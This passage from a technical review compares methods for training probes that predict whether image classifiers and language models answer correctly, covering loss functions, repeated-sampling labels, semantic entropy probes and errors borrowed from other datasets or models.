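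They compared their own steep slope loss with three standard losses. Two of these, cross-entropy and the focal loss, used right/wrong labels. The focal loss is a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the predictor already handles well. The third was ConfidNet's squared loss on the TCP. The table gives their results for predictors built from ViT, averaged over three runs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the percentage of right predictions that the predictor accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the percentage of wrong ones that it rejects.

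| Loss | ViT's predictions: TPR | TNR | AUROC | ResNet's predictions: TPR | TNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.99 | 0.02 | 0.516 | 99.90 | 0.20 | 0.512 |
| Focal | 99.15 | 1.35 | 0.524 | 93.66 | 7.71 | 0.513 |
| TCP | 99.73 | 0.00 | 0.601 | 94.25 | 0.00 | 0.662 |
| Steep slope | 87.52 | 38.27 | 0.737 | 68.32 | 67.53 | 0.743 |

With cross-entropy, the predictor accepted almost every image, and its ranking was close to chance. The zeros for the TCP loss are partly due to the threshold. A TCP predictor rejects an image only if its confidence is below $1/K$, which is 0.001 on ImageNet, so it accepts an image even at a confidence of 0.1. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it needs no threshold. Graded labels gave a better AUROC than right/wrong labels with both classifiers, and also when Luo and colleagues built the predictor from ResNet.

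The steep slope loss uses right/wrong labels but changes the cost of each mistake. Let $z$ be the predictor's score, positive for accepting and negative for rejecting. With the signs set to match Luo and colleagues' description, the losses for a right and a wrong prediction are

$$\ell_{\text{right}} = e^{-\alpha^{+} z/(1+|z|)} - e^{-\alpha^{+}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{wrong}} = e^{\alpha^{-} z/(1+|z|)} - e^{-\alpha^{-}}$$

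The fraction $z/(1+|z|)$ stays between −1 and 1, so neither loss can grow without limit, as cross-entropy can. The constants $\alpha^{+}$ and $\alpha^{-}$ set the steepness of the losses. For predictors built from ViT, Luo and colleagues chose 1 and 3. The loss for firmly rejecting a right prediction is then at most about 2.4, while the loss for firmly accepting a wrong one can reach about 20. This difference offsets the much larger number of right predictions.

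The predictor rejected 38% of ViT's errors, but also 12% of its correct predictions. The gain was smaller with predictors built from ResNet, which rejected 42% of ResNet's errors but only about 10% of ViT's in a single reported run.

Simply giving errors more weight in the cross-entropy loss didn't have this effect. At five times the weight, the predictor for ViT rejected 3% of the errors. At ten times, it rejected 56% of the errors and 54% of the right predictions, and at twenty times, nearly everything. The AUROC stayed between 0.508 and 0.521, so the weights changed the average confidence but left the ranking close to chance. A more elaborate scheme, the class-balanced loss, raised the AUROC to 0.656.

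The steep slope loss also helped on unfamiliar images. Luo and colleagues redrew the validation images in other artistic styles, which cut ViT's accuracy to 15.9%. The cross-entropy predictor accepted 99.98% of the wrong predictions. The steep slope predictor rejected 81% of them, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones.

The ImageNet comparison leaves out the classifier's own highest probability, which requires no extra computation, so we can't tell whether any of the trained predictors was worth the effort. The AUPR-Error figures are also hard to use. The steep slope loss scores 10.26 on ViT's predictions, although a random ranking would score about 16.1, the percentage of errors. Its AUROC of 0.737 is better than chance, so the scores probably entered the AUPR-Error calculation in reverse order.

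More importantly, Luo and colleagues did not establish the cause of the failure. They attribute it to the large majority of right predictions and the difficulty of telling right from wrong predictions on complex images. But they trained every predictor on images that the classifiers had also trained on. DEUP's explanation, that errors on training images are a poor guide to errors on new images, would also fit the results. Only a predictor trained on held-out images could show which explanation is correct.

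Qu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation*, tried to make a predictor less dependent on the share of right answers in its training data. They used meta-learning, which trains a model to do well on data unlike the data it has just learned from. Each round takes a trial step on one batch of examples and tests the result on a second batch with a random share of right predictions, from 0 to 100%. The actual update then reduces the loss on both batches. Alternate rounds vary the type of image instead of the share of right predictions.

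Adding this to the steep slope loss on ImageNet raised the AUROC from 0.737 to 0.786. On the easier datasets, AUPR-Error improved only slightly over plain ConfidNet, from 45.89 to 47.05 on MNIST and from 49.94 to 50.30 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary resampling lowered the MNIST score to 33.57.

None of these losses and training schemes creates new errors. When Qu and colleagues need a batch of only wrong predictions, they have to fill it with errors the classifier has already made. Luo and colleagues report that on MNIST, where the classifier was 99.1% accurate on test images, even the steep slope predictor rejected none of the wrong predictions.

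### Applying this to language models

The image researchers knew which pictures their classifiers were trained on. Developers of language models often keep the training data secret, which makes it hard for an outside researcher to follow DEUP's rule or to use its marker for training examples. Splitting the data and retraining doesn't help either, because it would mean training the language model several times.

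Questions written after the model's training ended are the safest held-out set. However, such sets are small and a strong model gets few of the questions wrong, so they yield few errors, as happened with MNIST. A model with 90% accuracy would make about 20 errors on a set of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond.

The graded label transfers easily to multiple-choice questions, where the model gives each option a probability. A researcher can label each question with the probability of the correct option, which will vary across questions even if the model chooses correctly every time. Free-text answers are harder to label because many wordings can be right, but a researcher could instead use P(IK)'s labels, the share of right answers over repeated samples.

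Memorisation weakens this remedy too. If a model gives every correct option a probability between 0.99 and 1, a probe that always outputs 0.995 has a squared error of at most 0.000025, so there is almost nothing left to learn.

Long training may damage the confidence signal itself. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that image classifiers easily overfit in how well their confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, and that many popular calibration methods made this separation worse. Their remedy is to look for weights at which small changes barely affect the loss. This requires control over the model's training, which people who train probes for a finished language model don't have.

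At the end of their 2019 paper, Corbière and colleagues also proposed generating errors artificially, for example with adversarial training, which alters images so that the classifier fails on them. In 2020 Corbière and colleagues wrote that their approach was limited by the number of available errors, and suggested aggressive data augmentation, or heavily distorting the training images. Hager and colleagues' artificial uncertainty applies the same idea to language models, but weakens the model rather than changing the questions.

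## Labels from repeated sampling instead of observed errors

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it normally draws each token at random from its computed probabilities. Grading a single answer hides this variation. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, a question that the model would get wrong in one of five sampled answers can still be labeled 1 (correct). Sampling many answers can reveal these errors. Researchers can then count the correct answers if they have an answer key, or measure how much the answers disagree if they don't.

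### The share of right answers

Training P(IK), the probability that "I know", relies on an answer key. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. They graded each answer and added a copy of the question to the training set for it, labeled 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

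Suppose the greedy answer to a question is right, but only 24 of the 30 sampled answers are. The usual recipe would count the question as a positive example. P(IK)'s training set would contain 24 copies with the label 1 and six with the label 0, so the average loss over the copies is

$$L = -\big[\,0.8\log p + 0.2\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

This is lowest at $p = 0.8$. The apparently positive example now has a label of 0.8, which pulls the confidence down whenever it exceeds 0.8.

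Sampling also turns up rare errors. If a model gets each question wrong 1% of the time, 30 answers to each of 1,000 questions would include about 300 wrong ones, even if the greedy answers are all right. But the share of right answers is only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy on a single question, and about 74% of these questions would still have 30 right answers out of 30. Fewer samples make the estimate rougher. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), which uses P(IK) as a measure of how reliably a model retrieves an answer, takes 20 samples per question, so its shares move in steps of 0.05. For memorised questions that the model gets wrong once in 100,000 attempts, even 30,000 answers would probably include no errors.

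The share of sampled answers that are right also differs from the chance that the greedy answer is right. Suppose that 80% of the samples are right on each of ten questions, and all ten greedy answers are right. A probe that outputs 0.8 for each question is well calibrated for sampled answers but underestimates the accuracy of greedy answers by 0.2. If the deployed model doesn't sample answers the same way as when the labels were made, the probe's confidence should therefore be corrected.

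A middling share of correct answers can come from luck as well as from partial knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time. Similarly, a model that guesses among four options would get a label near 0.25, not 0.

The original P(IK) was trained by fine-tuning the whole model, not by fitting a probe on a frozen one. Kadavath and colleagues added an output at the last token of the question and trained it together with the model. Hager and colleagues use the name P(IK) for a probe applied after the answer, but they train it on one graded answer per question, so their results don't show how well labels from repeated sampling work.

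### How P(IK) did on other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on TriviaQA alone and then on four tasks together: TriviaQA, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, a story-completion task. They held out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from both training sets. The table gives the results for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters. For the AUROC, they counted a question as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right.

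| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times as high as when training also included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to nearly every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5. The GSM8K Brier scores make P(IK) look better than it is, because the model failed most of these problems and P(IK) was low for them.

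P(IK) had many wrong answers to learn from, but its confidence was still inaccurate on new tasks, though less so in larger models. The base probes were too confident, whereas P(IK) trained on trivia was usually too cautious on other tasks. After training on all four training tasks, it became too confident on GSM8K. Negative examples therefore stop confidence from rising towards 1 everywhere, but they don't guarantee that it will be accurate on a new kind of question.

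P(IK) also seems to depend more on how hard a question is in general than on what the particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size, A and B, trained on different data. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 trivia questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's average P(IK) was therefore only about 0.06 higher on the questions that it alone got right.

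P(IK) did respond to information in the prompt. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers placed a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question.

### Disagreement as a label

Without an answer key, a researcher can still check whether a model's sampled answers to a question agree. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement among the samples as the label. The label is based on semantic entropy, an existing measure of how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings.

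For each question, they stored the hidden state of one greedy answer and then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1. A second language model sorted these into groups, putting two answers together if each implied the other. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" fall into the same group, although their tokens differ. If $p_k$ is the share of the samples in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

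Suppose seven of ten answers to a question about Australia's capital mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The entropy is

$$-(0.7\log 0.7 + 0.2\log 0.2 + 0.1\log 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. The formula doesn't depend on which group is right, so seven answers of Sydney, two of Canberra and one of Melbourne also give 0.80.

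Kossen and colleagues turned these values into two labels, high and low. They chose the threshold $\gamma$ that makes the two groups as uniform as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

where each $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy of its group. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 1.9, the threshold falls between 0.3 and 1.6. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the stored hidden state. Sampling is only necessary for training. In use, the probe needs just one answer, or none at all if it reads the state right after the question. Hager and colleagues took this token position for their before-answer probe but kept correctness as the label.

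The same threshold applies to every kind of question, which can be a problem because some kinds have a lower maximum entropy. A yes-or-no question has only two possible meanings, so its entropy can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A model that guesses on such a question would have a lower entropy than the one that answered Canberra seven times out of ten. Kossen and colleagues found this problem in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Probes on even the early layers of Llama-2-7B predicted entropy very well there, probably because they only had to detect yes-or-no questions.

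### Entropy labels compared with correctness labels

Kossen and colleagues tested their probes on four question-answering datasets, using models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. It matters more to users whether the same scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

On new questions from the training datasets, the entropy probes predicted whether answers were correct about as well as probes trained on correctness. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC was at most 0.028 in either direction. On datasets left out of training, the entropy probes did better in all six combinations, by between 0.022 (Llama-2-70B, in one of its two set-ups) and 0.105 (Mistral-7B). Measuring semantic entropy directly worked better still, but requires ten extra answers to every question.

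Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations for the better transfer. The first is that disagreement is a property of the model, so it may be easier to read from a hidden state than correctness, which also depends on the outside world and on noisy grading. Their probes did predict entropy better than the correctness probes predicted correctness. The second explanation is that correctness probes learn shortcuts, such as recognising a subject in which the model is accurate. Such a shortcut would not work on a dataset with other subjects.

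These experiments leave open how well entropy labels work with a model that rarely errs. In one, Llama-2-7B answered only 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly, with an average entropy of 1.84. When the researchers added a text containing the answer, accuracy rose to 78% and average entropy fell to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although it had never trained on questions with such texts. This is good evidence that the probe had learned to detect uncertainty, but its training data included plenty of questions the model was uncertain about.

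Entropy probes also don't estimate the probability that a particular answer is wrong, which some uses require. A score of 0.9 means that the model's answers to the question would probably disagree, not that this answer is 90% likely to be wrong. Kossen and colleagues report only AUROC, which depends on how the scores rank answers and not on whether they are calibrated. Turning the score into a calibrated confidence would still require some graded answers, including wrong ones.

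### Easy questions produce no disagreement

On a saturated dataset, a model tends to give the same right answer every time. When it does, all the entropies are 0, so no threshold can divide them and the probe again has only one label to learn from. Not needing an answer key doesn't help here, because the answers to easy questions are already available.

A few stray samples don't necessarily solve this. Suppose a model gives an answer with the right meaning 99% of the time on each of 1,000 easy questions. With ten samples per question, about 96 questions would show some disagreement, usually a single odd answer and an entropy of 0.33. The threshold would label these 96 as high. But because every question carries the same 1% risk, chance alone determines which questions get that label, and no probe could predict it from the hidden states. The labels are only useful if the risk differs between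 questions.

A higher temperature would increase the disagreement by making unlikely tokens more probable. It takes effect after the model has computed the hidden state for the question, so it may magnify existing differences between questions but can't create new ones.

Entropy labels could help more if the researcher has hard questions without known answers. These are much easier to find than hard questions with an answer key, because users ask them and nobody has to work out or check the solutions. Kossen and colleagues suggest training on questions written by another language model, or on ordinary text. If a question is still open, the model also can't have memorised a published solution.

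Hager and colleagues don't clearly exclude hard questions without known answers. Their formal assumption rules out only hard questions with known answers, but elsewhere they describe the setting more strictly, as having no challenging data at any stage. Under the formal assumption, an entropy probe trained on unanswered hard questions would be a direct alternative to a probe trained on a weakened model. Their stated baseline is the base probe, so how the other two compare is still an open question.

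Such a comparison should use the same models and test sets and report calibration as well as ranking. The entropy probe would have the advantage of learning from the unmodified model on questions that are hard for it, while the weakened model comes with graded answers. I expect the outcome to depend on how often the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

### Confident errors

Semantic entropy is also 0 if all ten answers are Sydney, so an entropy probe would learn to treat a wrong answer as certain. P(IK) avoids this mistake because grading the answers gives the question a label of 0.

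*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Language models often learn these misconceptions from their training data and repeat them confidently. According to the paper, probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate right from wrong answers, but it gives no score for these probes.

They report that semantic entropy itself averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, with five samples per question. If each sample counts equally, one answer that differs in meaning from the other four gives an entropy of 0.50, so these averages suggest that the samples agreed completely on most questions, including most of those the model got wrong. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60, while probes trained on correctness reached 0.80 to 0.94.

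This doesn't contradict the results of Kossen and colleagues, because the questions were different. Their four datasets mostly test facts that a model may or may not have learned. A model that lacks the fact tends to give varying answers, so disagreement is a useful sign of error. TruthfulQA focuses on questions where the model has learned something false. Cho and colleagues found a similar split with another output-based measure, the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. For Qwen2-7B, this measure had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary datasets but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA.

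The tests also took different forms. Kossen and colleagues used answers that the model had produced itself. Cho and colleagues gave their correctness probes ready-made pairs, a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and read the hidden state at the end of each answer. Semantic entropy is measured per question, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. If Cho and colleagues also tested the entropy probes on these pairs, the training labels had not trained those probes to tell the two answers apart. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) also work with pairs, and they consider the two settings too different to compare directly.

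The high scores of the correctness probes need the same caution. Detecting false statements that someone else wrote is different from detecting a model's own errors, and Cho and colleagues say that a detector would not work with pairs in practice. Their correctness probes also transferred badly. When trained on TruthfulQA alone, the probes had an average AUROC of between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. This agrees with what Kossen and colleagues found about correctness labels.

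A probe might still catch some errors that its labels miss. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which a model with half a billion parameters gave the same wrong answer in every sample, while its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. A probe that had learned this direction from other questions could have flagged the answer, even though the entropy of the samples was near 0. But this is one illustrative case from a small model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

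How useful entropy labels are for a strong model depends on the kind of error it usually makes. If it mostly fails by guessing, hard questions without known answers would provide good labels. But if it mostly repeats the same mistake, such as applying a wrong formula, the labels would train the probe to rate those mistakes as certain. Finding out which kind of error is more common requires grading at least some answers to hard questions.

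### Sorting ungraded answers

HaloScope (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) also works with ungraded answers but infers the labels from the hidden states. According to *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false answers, HaloScope first estimates how strongly each hidden state belongs to a subspace (a small set of directions) associated with false answers. It then trains a classifier on these estimates as if they were labels.

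The benchmark covers 17 datasets and four main models. The table gives the average AUROC on its question-answering datasets. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on the hidden states of graded answers, and SEP stands for semantic entropy probe.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| SEP | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
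| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| HaloScope | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.592 | 0.566 |

The SEP row is doubtful evidence about entropy labels. Li and colleagues describe SEP as a probe that approximates semantic entropy, but on Llama-3.1-8B it ranked answers far better than semantic entropy did, at 0.810 against 0.625. A probe can outperform noisy labels by averaging over many questions, and labels based on five samples per question are noisy. But the gap is wide enough to suspect that the benchmark's version was trained on correctness labels, which were available for its training data. If so, its scores don't test entropy labels.

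HaloScope scored close to semantic entropy and well below the classifier that used graded answers. Cho and colleagues found that the direction separating right from wrong answers on one dataset often differed from the one on another, which may make the right direction hard to find without labels.

HaloScope can only find a direction for errors if some of the ungraded answers are wrong. An ungraded mixture of right and wrong answers from real users would be enough. With a saturated dataset, the hidden states still differ in topic, length and wording, so the method could sort right answers into two groups that have nothing to do with correctness. If the entropy were 0 on every question, the researcher could at least see that there is nothing to learn from, whereas HaloScope's estimates could look like usable labels.

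## Errors borrowed from other datasets and other models

If a model makes no errors on a researcher's own questions, the simplest remedy is to train the probe on other questions that the model gets wrong. Such questions can take little effort to produce. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) turned public tables into thousands of questions about which country a city is in, when a person was born and who won an Olympic event. A program can grade the answers, and the models got enough of them wrong to train a probe.

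Hager and colleagues rule out this remedy by assuming that the researcher has no hard questions with known answers. In practice, even a strong model is unlikely to know every minor politician's year of birth. But a probe trained on errors about birth years may not recognise other kinds of errors.

### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a before-answer probe, which reads the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the question. They subtract the average state of the questions that the model went on to get wrong from the average of those it got right:

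$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

The score of a new question is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A positive score means the state lies on the side of the right answers. The score is not a probability, so the main results are AUROCs.

They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer and other TriviaQA questions to compute $w$. About 160 graded questions were enough for a usable direction, and 2,560 did as well as all 48,540.

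They compared the direction with the model's own stated confidence and with a classifier trained on the same labels, whose only input was an embedding of the question. A separate model computes this embedding, a vector, from the question's text. The table gives AUROCs over the six models, with trivia as the only training data.

| Test questions | Direction, range | Direction, average | Text classifier, average | Stated confidence, average |
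|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.776 | 0.807 | 0.572 |
| Birth years | 0.680–0.825 | 0.749 | 0.657 | 0.577 |
| Cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.842 | 0.683 | 0.631 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.834 | 0.444 | 0.612 |
| Olympic medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.665 | 0.613 | 0.553 |
| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.557 | 0.575 | 0.543 |

The text classifier did slightly better than the direction on trivia. On other datasets, it lost most of its advantage over guessing, while the direction still ranked questions about cities and simple sums well. The hidden states therefore contain information about the model's chances of answering correctly that the text classifier did not capture.

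The ranking carried over better than the cut-off between "probably right" and "probably wrong". For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked the city questions with an AUROC of 0.840. But with the cut-off chosen on trivia, it sorted them into right and wrong with an accuracy of 0.500, compared with 0.774 for a direction and cut-off from the city questions. These accuracies probably give right and wrong answers equal weight, so a probe that labelled every question the same way would score 0.5. A researcher who borrows errors from another dataset may therefore get a good ranking but still need some graded answers from the new dataset to set the confidence.

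The trivia direction failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where its accuracy stayed at 0.50. A direction computed from GSM8K itself reached 0.65 to 0.67, so the hidden states did contain some information there. But the sample answers in the prompt gave only the final number, and the models solved just 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems, so they were probably answering mostly without written reasoning. The failure may therefore not extend to a probe that reads the state after the model has worked through the problem. If it does, it limits the remedy for strong models, because obscure facts are easy to collect but many of a strong model's important errors are probably errors of reasoning.

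Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also computed a direction from each dataset and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to each other. Only a few pairs, such as cities and birth years, were more similar, and these two were also closer to the trivia direction. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so most pairs were little more similar than expected by chance.

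The formula suggests why, since anything that differs on average between the two groups of questions becomes part of $w$. For example, if a model mostly answers correctly when a question is about a city in a large country, the direction will partly measure country size, which is useless for arithmetic. TriviaQA covers many subjects, so more of these accidental differences cancel out, which probably explains why its direction transferred best.

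### Which features survive a change of dataset

Srey and colleagues tested whether a different input to the probe would transfer better. Their seven datasets were of three types: short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). They trained the same linear probe on each of 19 features, which summarize what the model computes while answering. The table gives the AUROC for six of them. The first column averages five models, and the other two are for Qwen-3-8B alone, so the drop from the first column to the others is only approximate.

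| Feature | Same dataset | Other dataset, same type | Other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention to the latest tokens | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

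The lookback ratio measures, for every attention head, how much attention goes to the question compared with the answer so far. It transferred best between datasets of the same type but was only slightly better than guessing on datasets of other types. Internal variance was second worst on the training dataset but by far the best on datasets of other types. It consists of two measures of how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, plus the average entropy of the token probabilities. With only these three numbers as input, a probe can learn little about the particular dataset it is trained on.

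However, two of the three are unreliable on their own. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on a single measure of layer differences sometimes ranked the same test questions in nearly opposite orders, depending on the training dataset. The ranking of the features also changed substantially with Gemma-3-12B. The 0.746 figure comes from one model and one training run, so it is weak evidence that internal variance is generally the best choice.

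They also tried a small neural network and a convolutional network in place of the linear probe. These improved results for some of the weaker features on the training dataset but generally made transfer worse. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the same pattern with their text classifiers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a more flexible classifier raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.852 to 0.896 but lowered it on birth years from 0.630 to 0.560.

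Training on several datasets should make it harder for a probe to rely on the peculiarities of any one of them. Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 graded answers pooled from all seven datasets, then tested them on individual claims in longer texts, such as descriptions of films, cities and inventions. For comparison, they also trained probes on 256 claims from biographies. The table gives the average AUROC over eight groups of texts that neither kind of probe was trained on.

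| Method | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token hidden state, seven datasets | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Last-token hidden state, 256 biography claims | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Internal variance, seven datasets | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Token entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |

For a probe on the hidden state, 256 claims of a similar kind were more useful for training than 7,000 short answers. Internal variance did better for two of the three models, but no better than token entropy, which is one of the three numbers it uses and requires no labels. The borrowed labels therefore didn't measurably improve the ranking here. They might still have helped with calibration, which these averages don't measure.

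### Errors made by another model

Kapoor and colleagues had more success in 2024, when the models they studied still made plenty of errors on standard benchmarks. They adjusted the language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weights, so that training could change the hidden states as well as the classifier. The gain was clearest when the question format changed. After training on multiple-choice questions, the adjusted model did better on free-text questions than a probe trained on free-text questions using the unadjusted model's hidden states. Penalizing drift from the original model's predictions reduced the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, while the AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

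Adjusting the whole model helped transfer, even though a slightly larger probe hurt it. One likely reason is the training data, since flexibility does the most harm when all the cues come from a single dataset. Kapoor and colleagues drew on 16 datasets, while Srey and colleagues trained their flexible probes on one dataset at a time, with roughly 800 to 1,000 examples.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether one model can predict another's errors. Mistral 7B predicted which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B did. They conclude that such an estimator probably learns something that isn't specific to one model, and suggest using one strong open model to predict whether closed models' answers are right.

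Srey and colleagues found something similar with probes trained only on the judging model's own answers. When Qwen3-4B judged claims written by Gemma-3-12B, its internal-variance probe scored 0.629, compared with 0.591 for Gemma's own. But a lookback-ratio probe for Gemma scored 0.441 on claims by Qwen-3-8B, which is worse than guessing.

A researcher could therefore pair a strong model's hidden states with a weaker model's errors, which are easier to find. The probe would learn which questions are hard for the weaker model. If the strong model finds the same questions relatively hard, the ranking may be useful, but the probe's confidence would be too low because the strong model gets many of them right. The probe would also miss gaps that only the strong model has. Kadavath and colleagues found only a small difference between P(IK) for a model's own knowledge and P(IK) for another model's,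 which suggests that even ordinary training captures little about such gaps.

### A larger model as the reference

Comparing two models can also produce labels without any graded answers. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, do this for individual tokens. In their example about a Swedish lake, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" can continue in many ways. A small model may be uncertain in both cases, but it is missing a fact only in the first.

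A larger model's predictions on the same text are used to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Where the small model is uncertain about the next token, its uncertainty is labeled epistemic if the entropy of the larger model's prediction is near zero, and aleatoric if the larger model is uncertain too. A linear probe then learns to predict this label from the small model's hidden state, so the larger model is no longer needed once the probe is trained.

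The small model was LLaMA 7B and the large one was LLaMA 65B. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after both had finished training, because a model that has memorised a passage is confident about it for reasons a probe can't detect from the small model's hidden state. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 on such articles and above 0.8 on code, which it had not been trained on.

These scores are for an easy version of the task, in which the large model is either almost certain or about as uncertain as the small one, with nothing in between. But Ahdritz and colleagues tried to keep probes from doing well just by reading off the small model's entropy, which could work because the two models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens. They trained separate probes on narrow bands of that entropy, within which the correlation between the two models' entropies almost disappears.

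The method gives a smaller model an almost unlimited supply of labels, because any new text will work. But the labels reflect the larger model's confidence, not whether it is right. The method also labels uncertainty as aleatoric when both models lack the same knowledge, so a probe trained this way would treat that uncertainty as something no training could reduce.

The strongest model has no larger model to serve as a reference, so this method can't identify any of its missing knowledge. A model of similar strength from another developer could identify some of it, because models trained on different data learn different facts. Kadavath and colleagues compared two equally large models and found that each correctly answered hundreds of trivia questions that the other got wrong. The labels would still miss questions that neither model can answer, which may include many of the hardest ones.

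Ahdritz and colleagues also propose a test that uses only the model itself. The model suggests several next tokens. For each one, they build a prompt from the original text, the suggested token and the original text again, then measure the model's uncertainty about the next token. A model that lacks a fact tends to repeat the suggested token, whereas a model facing many natural continuations should be less likely to. This test predicted the larger model's confidence better than chance. For the strongest model, however, no larger model is available to check the results against.

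### Recognising the dataset instead of the error

The main danger with borrowed errors is that the probe learns which dataset a question comes from. Suppose a researcher combines 1,000 easy questions, 97% of which the model gets right, with 1,000 hard ones, 40% of which it gets right. A probe that can only tell the two datasets apart would give every easy question 0.97 and every hard one 0.40. On new questions drawn in the same way, its AUROC would be 0.83, its ECE 0, and its Brier score 0.135, compared with 0.216 for the best constant. But within each dataset, it would give the same score to the questions the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. It would also give 0.97 to a graduate-level question written in the style of the easy dataset.

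Computing the AUROC separately within each dataset shows that this probe fails, because it scores 0.5 on both. The check needs some errors in each dataset, but far fewer than training does.

A probe can take similar shortcuts within a dataset, for example by learning that the model is weak at law or that [long answers are often wrong]. Kapoor and colleagues tested for the first kind of shortcut by replacing the model's answers in the training data with wrong options while keeping the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. The adjusted model still did about as well as an ordinary frozen probe, though much worse than when it was trained on the real answers. Classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings also matched the frozen probe. A frozen probe can therefore reach its usual score without judging the answer.

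The swapped-answer test suits after-answer probes. A before-answer probe uses only the question, so it should be compared with a classifier that uses the text but not the model's hidden state. This comparison needs a dataset left out of training, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the text classifier did better than the probe on trivia. The left-out dataset should also be of a different type. The performance of Srey and colleagues' last-token probe drops sharply on other types of dataset, which a researcher who trained it on one short-answer dataset and tested it only on another would miss.

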